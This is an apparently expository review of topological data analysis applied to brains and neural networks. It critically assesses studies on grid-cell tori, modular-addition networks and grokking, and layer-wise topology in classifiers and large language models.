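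The same analysis compared the human matrix with six layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2015. None of the layers correlated significantly with the human data in RSA, and the topological test found every layer different from it. Only four of the six layers had any loops. RSA was arguably more informative here, because it distinguished the monkeys, who resembled the humans, from the network, while the topological test found both different from the humans.

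### Loops while people watch films

The paper also analysed fMRI recordings from 55 people watching two five-minute 3D film clips. Discarding the first minute of each clip left 120 measurements from each, one every two seconds. Each measurement was a point, so a loop would mean that activity in a brain area moved away from a pattern and returned by a different route. The researchers built 20 average distance matrices from areas in three parts of the visual system (V3, VO and PHC).

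The bootstrap threshold removed nearly all of the roughly 276 loops in each barcode. The researchers took the longest remaining loop for each part of the visual system and compared the three matrices in which those loops occurred. The test showed that the loops of all three matrices differed significantly from one another.

The difference between the matrices is hard to interpret because they were chosen for containing a surviving loop. The selection didn't require the three loops to come from the same clip or side of the brain, so the content of the film could contribute to the difference. fMRI signals also change slowly, so consecutive measurements resemble each other and trace a continuous path. If a film returns to an earlier kind of scene, that path can close into a loop even if the area doesn't represent anything cyclical.

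Across the brain and GoogLeNet data, the paper reports ten comparisons in enough detail to count: one between species, six between GoogLeNet and humans, and three between visual areas. All ten found a difference. A positive result is hard to interpret without a case in which the test correctly finds two representations alike, such as the same area in two groups of people.

### A torus that theory had predicted

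For grid cells, researchers had a theory of how many loops to expect before the decisive recordings. Lin and Kriegeskorte had no such theory, and neither did the researchers who studied the human and monkey data. Grid cells are neurons in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, which helps the animal keep track of its position. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation but shifted in position.

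When the rat moves by one step of the pattern, the whole module returns to the same activity. The module's activity therefore depends only on the rat's position within one repeating tile, which is a rhombus. A rat that leaves the tile on one side re-enters it on the opposite side. Gluing each pair of opposite sides together makes a torus, which has one component, two independent loops and one void.

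Theories of continuous attractor networks also predict that the torus will persist when the surroundings change and even when the animal sleeps, because connections between the cells hold the activity on it. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in three rats. They recorded between 65 and 149 suitable grid cells at once in each of six modules, treated the activity at each moment as a point, and reduced the points to six dimensions with PCA. While the rats searched for food in an open box, the barcode for each module had the four long bars of a torus.

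As a control, the experimenters randomly shifted each cell's spike times, which preserves the cell's own firing pattern but destroys its timing relative to other cells. None of 1,000 shuffled recordings produced bars as long as the four real ones. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because it rules out only the possibility that the cells' firing is unrelated. The results under other conditions are more persuasive.

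On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagonal patterns became distorted, but the torus remained. Gardner and colleagues used the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus, given by a pair of angles, and found that most cells fired around a single position. The cells kept these positions from one environment to the other. The average correlation between a cell's maps of firing on the torus in the two environments was 0.79, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the open box better than the rat's physical position did.

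The recordings made during sleep were the strongest control. The torus appeared in five of six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep, and the cells largely kept their positions on it. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, distinguish loops imposed by periodic inputs such as head direction from structure that a network generates itself. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, and a flat room isn't a torus, so neither the rat's movements nor the room can easily explain the shape.

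The torus was clearer in some recordings than in others. Di Sarra and colleagues reanalysed the data and scored how closely each barcode resembled that of a torus, from 0 to 1, with separate scores for the loops and the void. Seven of nine recordings scored above 0.6 on both. The module from the third rat, which also didn't show a torus in sleep, scored only 0.34 for the void. The result also depended on a preprocessing step that selected the moments when the cells were most active. The torus was much less clear when moments were chosen at random.

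Their reanalysis also weakens the argument that a torus implies an attractor network. In their simulation, unconnected cells with hexagonal firing patterns and a shared rhythm produced barcodes much like the real ones. A toroidal barcode in an awake animal therefore doesn't show that connections between cells create the torus. But the rat's position drives the firing in this simulation, so it poorly explains the torus during sleep. Gardner and colleagues likewise base their argument for attractor networks on the torus persisting across conditions.

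*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. It appeared both in electrode recordings and in calcium imaging, which measures activity through fluorescence. The mice could move in only one dimension, so finding a two-dimensional torus is further evidence that the structure doesn't simply reflect behaviour.

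Gardner and colleagues didn't test whether RSA or CKA would have missed the torus. Earlier studies had found that correlations between pairs of grid cells stay stable across environments and sleep, which suggested an attractor network before anyone had recorded enough cells to see its shape. Topology added a direct test of that shape. Lin and Kriegeskorte explain that ordinary RSA is poorly suited to such a test because it needs a model that predicts particular distances, and a torus can be thick, thin or unevenly stretched, with a different distance matrix each time. A barcode can test for the two loops and the void without a model of those distances.

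## Networks trained on modular addition

For networks trained on modular addition, as for grid cells, researchers know which shape to expect. Such a network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n-1$ and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by $n$. The answers are cyclic because counting up from $n-1$ leads back to 0. Researchers had also worked out, without topology, how trained networks compute the answer, so one can check whether homology finds the structure that a network uses.

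### Adding numbers on a circle

The network learns a vector for each number, which researchers call its embedding. In the simplest circular arrangement, the embedding of $a$ is

$$E_a=\big(\cos(2\pi ka/n),\ \sin(2\pi ka/n)\big),$$

where the frequency $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the embeddings go round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $n$. With $n=12$ and $k=1$, this is an ordinary clock face with 30° between neighbouring numbers. Adding 10 and 3 means adding 300° and 90°, which gives 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates:

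$$\cos(300°+90°)=0.5\times0-(-0.866)\times1=0.866,$$
$$\sin(300°+90°)=(-0.866)\times0+0.5\times1=0.5.$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$. For example, when $n = 12$, $k = 1$ and the correct answer is 1, that answer scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

These 12 embeddings form the evenly spaced ring whose loop lasts from 0.52 to 1.73. With $k=5$, the numbers occupy the same positions in a different order, with each number next to those 5 away from it. With $k=3$, the numbers share only four positions, three to each. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains that every number has its own position if $k$ and $n$ have no common factor greater than 1. When $n$ is prime, as in most experiments, this holds for every frequency from 1 to $n-1$.

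Two networks that use different frequencies can have representations with the same topology but low pairwise similarity scores. If one network used the 12-point circle with $k=1$ and another the circle with $k=5$, linear CKA between them would be 0 and RSA −0.19, but their barcodes would be identical. Multiplying one network's inputs by 5 modulo 12 before the comparison would line up the two circles and raise both scores to 1.

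### Several circles at once

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on addition modulo 113. They treated each coordinate of the embeddings as a function of the input number and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

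Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. The network therefore uses the circles, and a barcode alone could not have shown that it does.

Having several circles makes the loop harder for homology to find. In a simulation of training on this task, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) found circles of equal size in perpendicular planes. Suppose that the five circles found by Nanda and colleagues were also of equal size, and scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two numbers that differ by $m$ is then

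$$d^2(m)=2-\tfrac25\sum_{k}\cos(2\pi km/113),$$

where the sum runs over the five frequencies. The nearest neighbours are numbers that differ by 16, and they lie 0.98 apart, not much less than the typical distance of about 1.4. At a threshold of 1.1, each number has edges to ten others but no three numbers form a triangle. The complex has 565 edges on 113 points, which gives $565-113+1=453$ independent loops. By a threshold of 1.21, triangles have filled them all.

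No $H_1$ bar in this example can be longer than about 0.22. Each of the five circles alone, scaled to radius 1, would have a bar of length 1.68. The Fourier transform finds the planes in which each circle is easy to see, whereas homology computed on the full embedding mixes the circles.

### The loop during grokking

Networks trained on modular addition often memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones. Test accuracy then rises suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, test accuracy reached almost 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data, long after training accuracy had.

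Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (*Topological Signatures of Grokking*, 2026) computed barcodes throughout this process. They trained two-layer transformers and MLPs (plain networks without attention) on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. They used 20, 25 or 30 per cent of all pairs for training, with five random starting points for each setting. One point cloud contained the embeddings, with one point per number in 128 dimensions. Others contained activations from later layers for the test inputs.

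For modulus 197, the bars in the embedding changed as follows:

| Network | Longest $H_1$ bar before | Longest $H_1$ bar after | Total $H_1$ length before | Total $H_1$ length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about 0.08 | 0.20–0.25 | about 20 | 30–50 |
| MLP | about 0.08 | 0.29–0.35 | about 20 | 30–70 |

The longest bar also grew for the other two moduli. In the MLP's third hidden layer, it reached 0.4 to 0.5 for modulus 197.

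The embedding is far from a single clean ring, although Tang and colleagues describe the result as a dominant loop. If no bar in the transformer is longer than 0.25, a total length of 30 requires at least 120 bars. The five-circle calculation predicts many short loops, and its limit of 0.22 is close to the measured values. This agreement is only suggestive because it depends on how Tang and colleagues scaled the point clouds and how many frequencies their networks learned.

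To test whether the loop depends on generalising, Tang and colleagues randomly permuted some of the training labels. With up to 10 per cent permuted, the transformer still generalised and its longest $H_1$ bar still grew. With 20 per cent or more, it did not generalise within 60,000 training steps, and the correlation between the bar's length and test accuracy was almost zero. Such a correlation is bound to be weak when accuracy barely changes, but the bar also grew less as more labels were permuted. In the MLP's deeper layers, the correlation was still at least 0.5 with half the labels permuted, and it disappeared only when all of them were.

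Clusters tracked the change about as well as loops did. In the transformer's embedding, with no labels permuted, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the longest $H_1$ bar and −0.75 with the total length of the $H_0$ bars. With 10 per cent permuted, the correlations were 0.69 and −0.91. The length of the minimum spanning tree therefore also detects the transition, though it doesn't identify a ring. The loop was less reliable in the transformer's second layer, where its correlation with accuracy was −0.23 without permuted labels.

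Tang and colleagues also trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, which have no obvious cyclic structure. The longest $H_1$ bar grew gradually instead of jumping, and no loop clearly dominated. This suggests that the jump seen with modular addition isn't a general effect of training, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, studied arithmetic modulo 97 in a 48-layer transformer. A plot of the embedding's principal components changed from a disordered cloud into a ring, and the embedding's Fourier transform became concentrated in a few frequencies. They used homology to check that the ring wasn't an artefact of the plot, since a spiral staircase seen from above also looks like a closed ring. The longest $H_1$ bar grew sharply at the transition, to well above its length in random clouds. A separate test of the angles showed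 that the numbers followed the right cyclic order, which a barcode can't show.

Fourier analysis or principal components had therefore already revealed the circular structure in both studies. In one run by Tang and colleagues, the embedding's spectrum concentrated in a few frequencies, and accuracy based on those frequencies closely followed test accuracy.

Homology may be more useful when researchers don't know which Fourier transform to apply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. The ordinary Fourier transform spreads its embedding over many frequencies, but a transform suited to multiplication gives only a few, because multiplication becomes addition when each nonzero number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent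 doesn't change the barcode, so homology could in principle detect a ring before anyone had found the right order. With several circles at once, though, it would face the same difficulty as it does for addition.

### Whether the loop comes before the jump

In the transformers studied by Tang and colleagues, test accuracy jumped about 1,000 steps before the loop appeared in the barcode. They saved each network every 500 steps, so this lag spans only two checkpoints. In the MLPs, the two changes happened at about the same time.

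Nanda and colleagues found that performance based only on the key frequencies improved steadily before test accuracy jumped. On their account, the circles form while the network still relies on memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps later, as weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, removes what the network memorised. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' suggestion that the transformer first finds a correct method and then rearranges its representation.

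The two findings are compatible if homology detects the circles only some time after they form. A circle may already exist in a few directions while memorised information adds variation in many others, which would hide the circle just as high-dimensional noise does. The barcode would then change only once that variation had shrunk. Computing barcodes separately in the plane of each key frequency throughout training would test this explanation.

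Tan and colleagues argue that the output weights first form a circle and then pull the embeddings into the same plane, and that only afterwards can the network generalise perfectly. Their argument is mainly theoretical, however, and assumes that the output weights lie in a plane.

### Clock and Pizza

A circular embedding doesn't determine how the network does the addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which learns how much weight to give each token, and the other had fixed attention weights. Both learned circular embeddings, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

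The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying coordinates, as in the sum of 10 and 3. The network with fixed attention seemed to use the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two embeddings. On the 12-point clock, the average of 10 and 3 is $(0.25, 0.067)$. This point lies on the line through the centre at 15°, as does the average of every other pair whose sum is 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the region, shaped like a pizza slice, that contains the average.

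Averaging fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock, the averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the correct answers are 8 and 10. The Pizza score for an answer is therefore the Clock score multiplied by

$$\lvert\cos(\pi k(a-b)/n)\rvert,$$

which is small for nearly opposite numbers. Networks can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. In the network with fixed attention, one circle alone gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

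The evidence for two algorithms came from the networks' outputs. After Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding of the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured gradient symmetricity, which is how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. It should be near 1 for Pizza and lower for Clock. It was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the other network.

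### A torus or a disc

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two networks use essentially the same algorithm. They also trained networks on addition modulo 59, including two simpler ones without attention. MLP-Add adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ and processes the sum. MLP-Concat joins the two embeddings end to end, which keeps them separate.

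They analysed the neurons in a layer in groups that shared a main frequency $f$, rather than all together. To find each neuron's main frequency, they recorded the input to its nonlinear step for all $59^2=3{,}481$ pairs of numbers and applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Each group gave a cloud with one point per pair of numbers and one coordinate per neuron, so every circle had its own cloud.

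Earlier work had found that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),\qquad \theta_a=2\pi fa/n,$$

where the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ activate the neuron most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, expanding the cosines gives

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi .$$

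Every neuron then depends on the same two sums, so the cloud lies in a plane and fills a disc. If the phases vary independently, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$ remain separate coordinates. The circles for $a$ and $b$ together form a torus in four dimensions, and the disc is a projection of that torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random starting points for each kind:

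| Shape | $(\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2)$ | Where it mostly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | $(1,0,0)$ | first layer of MLP-Add and both transformers |
| Torus | $(1,2,1)$ | first layer of MLP-Concat |
| Circle | $(1,1,0)$ | later layers and scores for the answers |

The first layer formed a disc in both the network with ordinary attention and the network with fixed attention. If ordinary attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, that network's first layer should have formed a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same disc in the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, also found that a Clock network and a Pizza network combined their frequencies in much the same way.

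These results weaken the claim that the networks learn two separate algorithms, but they don't show that the networks are identical. Matching Betti numbers alone would be weak evidence, but the formula for the neurons also predicts the coordinates of the disc. However, some neurons in the network with ordinary attention also respond directly to $a+b$, as the Clock algorithm requires.

The comparison across 703 networks of each kind is also less clear than Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest. Their measure of difference is 0 for identical distributions. Measured by which inputs activate each neuron most, the difference was 0.03 between the two transformers and about 0.2 between either of them and MLP-Concat. Measured by gradient symmetricity, it was 0.78 between the two transformers, and each differed even more from MLP-Add. A reasonable reading is that both transformers rely mainly on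 adding vectors, and that ordinary attention contributes some Clock-like computation.

Learned attention also isn't necessary for modular addition. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, fixed the attention weights to be equal, and in all ten runs the networks learned the task without the usual delay.

Principal components had already separated the disc from the torus. For MLP-Add and both transformers, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, while for MLP-Concat the first four explained about 25 per cent each. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used homology to confirm the holes and to classify hundreds of networks without inspecting each plot. Counting the large principal components would also have separated discs from tori automatically, but not discs from circles, because both lie in a plane.

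Homology did not reliably distinguish discs from rings. It classified some clouds of answer scores as discs, but in every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the cloud was a ring with a small hole. Such holes can be small because, in the Pizza formula for a single frequency with $n=59$, the distance from the centre ranges from 1 down to about 0.03. The loop's bar is then short enough to dismiss as noise.

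## How the topology of activations changes across layers and training

Researchers could check homology against a known algorithm for modular addition. For most networks, nobody knows which shape to expect, so researchers instead track how the topology changes from layer to layer or during training. They need to compare any trend with changes in simpler properties, because a barcode can also change when points move closer together, spread over fewer directions or gain new neighbours.

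### Classifiers that simplify their inputs

In the best-known work of this kind, *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argued that classifiers work by simplifying the topology of their data. They built three datasets, each with two tangled classes. In the simplest, one class fills nine discs and the other fills the larger disc around them, so their Betti numbers $(\beta_0,\beta_1)$ are $(9,0)$ and $(1,9)$. The other two datasets consist of interlocked rings and nested spheres. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks classified every training point and almost every new point correctly. By the last layers, each class had nearly always become a single piece without holes.

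They also trained a small network with three neurons per layer to recognise five discs in a square. In layers 2 to 8, the discs formed 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 separate pieces. In the larger experiments, too, most of the simplification happened in the later layers. According to the paper's abstract, deep networks spread the change more evenly, but Ballester and colleagues note that depth made little difference to how the change was distributed.

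Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the fewest links connecting them, rather than using Euclidean distance directly. They set the number of neighbours so that the input data had the correct Betti numbers, then kept it the same at every layer.

A change in average distance can't explain Naitzat and colleagues' result, because shrinking the whole cloud leaves every point's neighbours the same. A change in neighbour overlap is a more serious alternative explanation. Their Betti numbers can change between two layers only if some points acquire new neighbours, so overlap must fall wherever the topology changes. Overlap can also fall without a change in topology. They varied depth, width and activation function, but did not compare Betti numbers with neighbour overlap.

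Networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, simplified the data faster than networks with the smooth function tanh. ReLU can collapse many points into one, whereas tanh is continuous and invertible, so in exact arithmetic it cannot close a hole. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the simplification in tanh networks to rounding errors, but squeezing could also produce it. If an invertible map flattens a ring into a very thin ellipse, sampled points on opposite sides become neighbours and the loop is no longer detected, although the underlying curve still has a hole.

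Part of the simplification also follows from the task. Training pushes all outputs for one class towards the same value, so an accurate classifier ends with one cluster per class regardless of what happens in the intermediate layers. Those layers provide more informative evidence, but the experiments on them with real data were much more limited. Naitzat and colleagues considered standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 largely out of reach for their method.

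Later studies did analyse such images. Purvine and colleagues measured the distance between the barcodes of every pair of convolutional layers in ResNet-18. The distances formed a grid pattern like the one Kornblith and colleagues found with CKA. Kornblith and colleagues attributed theirs to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The pattern in the barcode distances hardly changed across 100 networks with different random initialisations. Topology therefore changes reproducibly with depth, but this result doesn't show that it becomes simpler. Purvine and colleagues left a fuller comparison with CKA to future work.

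Świder analysed each class of CIFAR-100 separately and found that the changes differed between plain convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. The topology changed more gradually in networks with more layers. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network altered the topology of its middle and final layers but left that of the initial layers fairly similar to before.

*AdaBet* (2025) uses the number of loops in each layer to decide which layers to retrain. On a pre-trained VGG-16 network and photographs of pets, counting loops ranked the layers much as the simpler method of counting clusters did. Both rankings resembled the accuracy reached by training each layer on its own. *AdaBet* describes the loop ranking as more fine-grained, but counting clusters captured the main pattern.

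### Following loops through a language model

Separate barcodes for layers 9 and 10 don't show whether a loop in layer 9 is the same as a loop in layer 10. To match features across layers, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, use zigzag persistence, which tracks features through a sequence of complexes that can both gain and lose simplices.

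They represent each prompt by the activation of its last token, so every layer gives a cloud with one point per prompt. Within a layer, they link each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and fill in groups whose members are all linked, up to five points. They then form the intersection of each two adjacent layers, which keeps only the links and filled groups present in both:

$$K_1\supseteq K_1\cap K_2\subseteq K_2\supseteq K_2\cap K_3\subseteq K_3\supseteq\cdots$$

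Ordinary persistent homology requires each complex to contain the one before it, but zigzag persistence allows inclusions in either direction. An algebraic theorem guarantees that the result is still a list of intervals. When the method is applied across layers, each interval runs from the layer where a feature appears to the layer where it disappears.

A topological feature can persist across layers while the prompts along its edge change. For example, suppose that prompts a, b, c and d form a loop in layer 1, and that a fifth prompt, e, forms a filled triangle with d and a. In layer 2, the link between d and a breaks and the others remain. The loop survives because it can run from d to a through e. If layer 3 restores the link between d and a and adds one between a and c, three triangles fill the loop and its interval ends.

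Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. They took 8,000 prompts each from film reviews, a general text collection, mathematics problems and computer code, and divided each group into 16 sets of 500. Loops were by far the most common holes, and they set $k=4$ because it gave the most holes overall. With this setting, a connected graph of 500 prompts can have up to 1,501 loops before any triangles fill them. Most of these loops are probably accidents of the neighbour graph rather than meaningful rings.

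To summarise the intervals, they calculate what fraction of the loops in layer $\ell$ are present in every layer from there to layer $i$. Calling this $\mathcal Z(\ell,i)$, they average it over all other layers:

$$\bar{\mathcal Z}(\ell)=\frac{\sum_i|\ell-i|^{\alpha}\,\mathcal Z(\ell,i)}{\sum_i|\ell-i|^{\alpha}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ emphasises survival into nearby layers, and a positive $\alpha$ survival into distant ones.

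One study describes four phases across the layers. Early layers create many short-lived loops, and middle layers create loops that last. From the middle to the late layers, the relations among prompts change little. In the last two or three layers, many new loops appear and few old ones survive. The same broad pattern appeared across all four models and text sources, and in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports three phases in three newer models, with a single stable phase in the middle. The number of phases therefore seems less certain than the contrast between the stable middle layers and the layers at either end.

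The weighting also exaggerates that contrast. Even if 18 per cent of loops disappeared at every step, the average in a 32-layer model with $\alpha=2$ would be about 0.02 at either end and 0.11 in the middle, because a middle layer is never more than 16 layers from any other. The peak for long-lived loops in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence on its own, but a separate, unweighted count also showed that loops born in the second half of Llama 3 tended to last longer. The curve for $\alpha=-1$ is less affected, since the same calculation gives 0.43 at the ends and 0.51 in the middle. The measured curve rises until the second half of the model and then levels off, which constant turnover wouldn't produce.

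Average distance and overall spread can't explain these curves, because a nearest-neighbour graph doesn't depend on either. Neighbour overlap might, because each intersection consists of the links that two adjacent layers share, and few loops can survive when few links do. Gardinazzi and colleagues also tested a version that removed the shortest links, which left several hundred separate clusters. The clusters followed qualitatively the same curve as the loops, so the pattern isn't specific to loops. Plotting the fraction of shared links at each layer would be the natural control, but the paper compares zigzag persistence with simpler measures only when removing layers.

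Shuffling the words within each film review tests whether the phases depend on meaning. Shuffling made loops survive less well in the second half of the model but hardly changed the number of short-lived loops. Coherent text therefore makes the later arrangement more stable, but the early turnover does not depend on it.

Gardinazzi and colleagues give a small example in which a loop is easier to interpret. They asked Mistral which month comes four months after each of the twelve months, and analyzed the activations with $k=2$. The activations for the month names had a persistent loop from layer 5 to layer 14, and the activations at the answer position had one from layer 21 to layer 32. Separate barcodes for each layer would also show these loops, but zigzag persistence shows that the loop stays the same across each range of layers.

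### Removing layers

If a run of layers barely changes how prompts relate to one another, the model may work nearly as well without it. Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the layers where $\bar{\mathcal Z}$ for nearby layers was within 10 per cent of its maximum. They compared this rule with two existing criteria, the angular distance of Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) and the Block Influence score of Men, Xu and colleagues (2024). Both criteria compare a prompt's activation before and after a layer or block of layers, without using relations between prompts. When set to remove the same number of layers, the two criteria selected the same ones.

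The accuracies below are percentages for the full model, the model pruned with zigzag persistence and the model pruned by similarity, in that order. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which noun a sentence refers to.

| Model | Layers cut: zigzag | Layers cut: similarity | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 | 21–28 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
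| Llama 3 | 20–28 | 20–28 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29 | 19–28 | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29 | 18–28 | not tested | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

The blocks chosen by the two approaches never differ by more than one layer at each end. In Mistral, cutting layer 29 instead of layer 19 kept the MMLU score 15 points higher. In Llama 2, cutting layer 20 instead of layer 28 lowered the score by almost 7 points. Across all 21 comparisons, including four other benchmarks, zigzag persistence did better in eight, worse in seven and the same in six. In this test, zigzag persistence found removable layers about as well as much simpler measures, which gives little reason to prefer it for this purpose.

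### Holes among the tokens of a sentence

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, treat each token as a point, so that a single sentence forms a cloud. They summarise its holes with a number that they call perforation:

$$\phi(s)=\beta_1\log 2+\beta_2\log 3+\beta_3\log 5+\cdots$$

The weights are the logarithms of successive prime numbers. A torus has two loops and one void, so its perforation is $2\log2+\log3\approx2.48$. Because whole numbers have unique prime factorisations, the perforation of a single sentence determines all its Betti numbers from $\beta_1$ upwards. The main results average perforation over 2,000 sentences, and this average does not determine the Betti numbers.

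Fitz and colleagues first trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In English, German and Japanese, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens within about 20 passes through the training data. With no voids, a perforation of 15 would correspond to about 22 loops. Over the same period, the perforation of the word embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero.

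The transformers behaved differently. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, perforation dropped early in training and stayed below about 2 in all six layers. In a third kind of language model, built from convolutions, perforation in the middle layers settled between 3 and 6. Fitz and colleagues suggest that full connections between tokens keep the transformer's representations free of holes. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the models also differed in training data and other design choices.

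They also trained LSTMs on sentences of randomly chosen words, either keeping natural word frequencies or making every word equally likely. Perforation stayed near zero in both cases, so natural word frequencies alone don't explain its rise in the LSTM. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, perforation vanished on both kinds of random text, as it had on natural text.

These controls vary the text and the network but don't compare perforation with a simpler measure of the same clouds. Average distance is unlikely to explain the results, since enlarging a cloud doesn't change the number of loops in its barcode. A more plausible explanation is the number of directions over which the tokens spread. Points near a straight line form no loops, whereas random points in many dimensions form many by chance. An LSTM trained on random words has no useful context to store, so its hidden states may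 vary in only a few directions. A transformer's cloud may also be nearly one-dimensional if a few large coordinates dominate it. One could test this explanation by counting the principal components that hold most of the variance and comparing the cloud's perforation with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance.

### Topology during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares topological measures with simpler ones, a comparison most of the other studies omit. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B on responses that people had preferred. One version of the data emphasised helpfulness, another harmlessness, and a third mixed the two. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions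 to them.

Malhotra and colleagues treated the 250 last-token activations for each type of test prompt as a point cloud. They computed Vietoris-Rips barcodes from samples of 160 points and measured the Wasserstein distance between the barcodes of successive checkpoints. Wasserstein distance pairs up the bars, as bottleneck distance does, but it combines all the shifts instead of taking only the largest.

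This rate of change peaked early in both $H_0$ and $H_1$. With checkpoints every five steps, the $H_1$ peak came at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. Each step used 32 examples, so the two larger models changed fastest within their first 320 examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of the checkpoints than when the checkpoints were randomly reordered. Repeating the runs with different random seeds in three of the models gave nearly the same curves.

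The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and its mean pairwise distance all showed the same early burst, so detecting the main event didn't require homology. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the change in variance then fell to their lowest level by about step 35, while the $H_1$ distance remained higher. Phi-3 showed a similar difference. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects continuing reorganisation that the simpler statistics miss.

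That conclusion may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish that the continuing change involves meaningful loops. Mean distance and variance are averages, so they barely change when some points move closer together and others move apart. These movements don't cancel out in $H_1$ distance. However, $H_1$ distance also responds to chance loops. Malhotra and colleagues found about 238 $H_1$ bars in a Gaussian cloud of matching size and dimension, and small movements of individual points would shift many such bars. The average absolute change in pairwise distances, or the fraction of neighbours that each point keeps, would be more comparable to $H_1$ distance, and either might also show continuing change after the burst.

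The three kinds of training data produced indistinguishable paths during the burst, with $p$-values of at least 0.92 in the three models tested with several seeds. By the end of training, the barcodes differed, mostly in statistics of $H_1$ bar lengths. All three kinds of data moved the barcode statistics in broadly the same direction, and the harmless data generally moved them furthest. However, the final comparisons use only one run for each kind of data, so they can't show whether the differences are larger than those between two runs on the same data.

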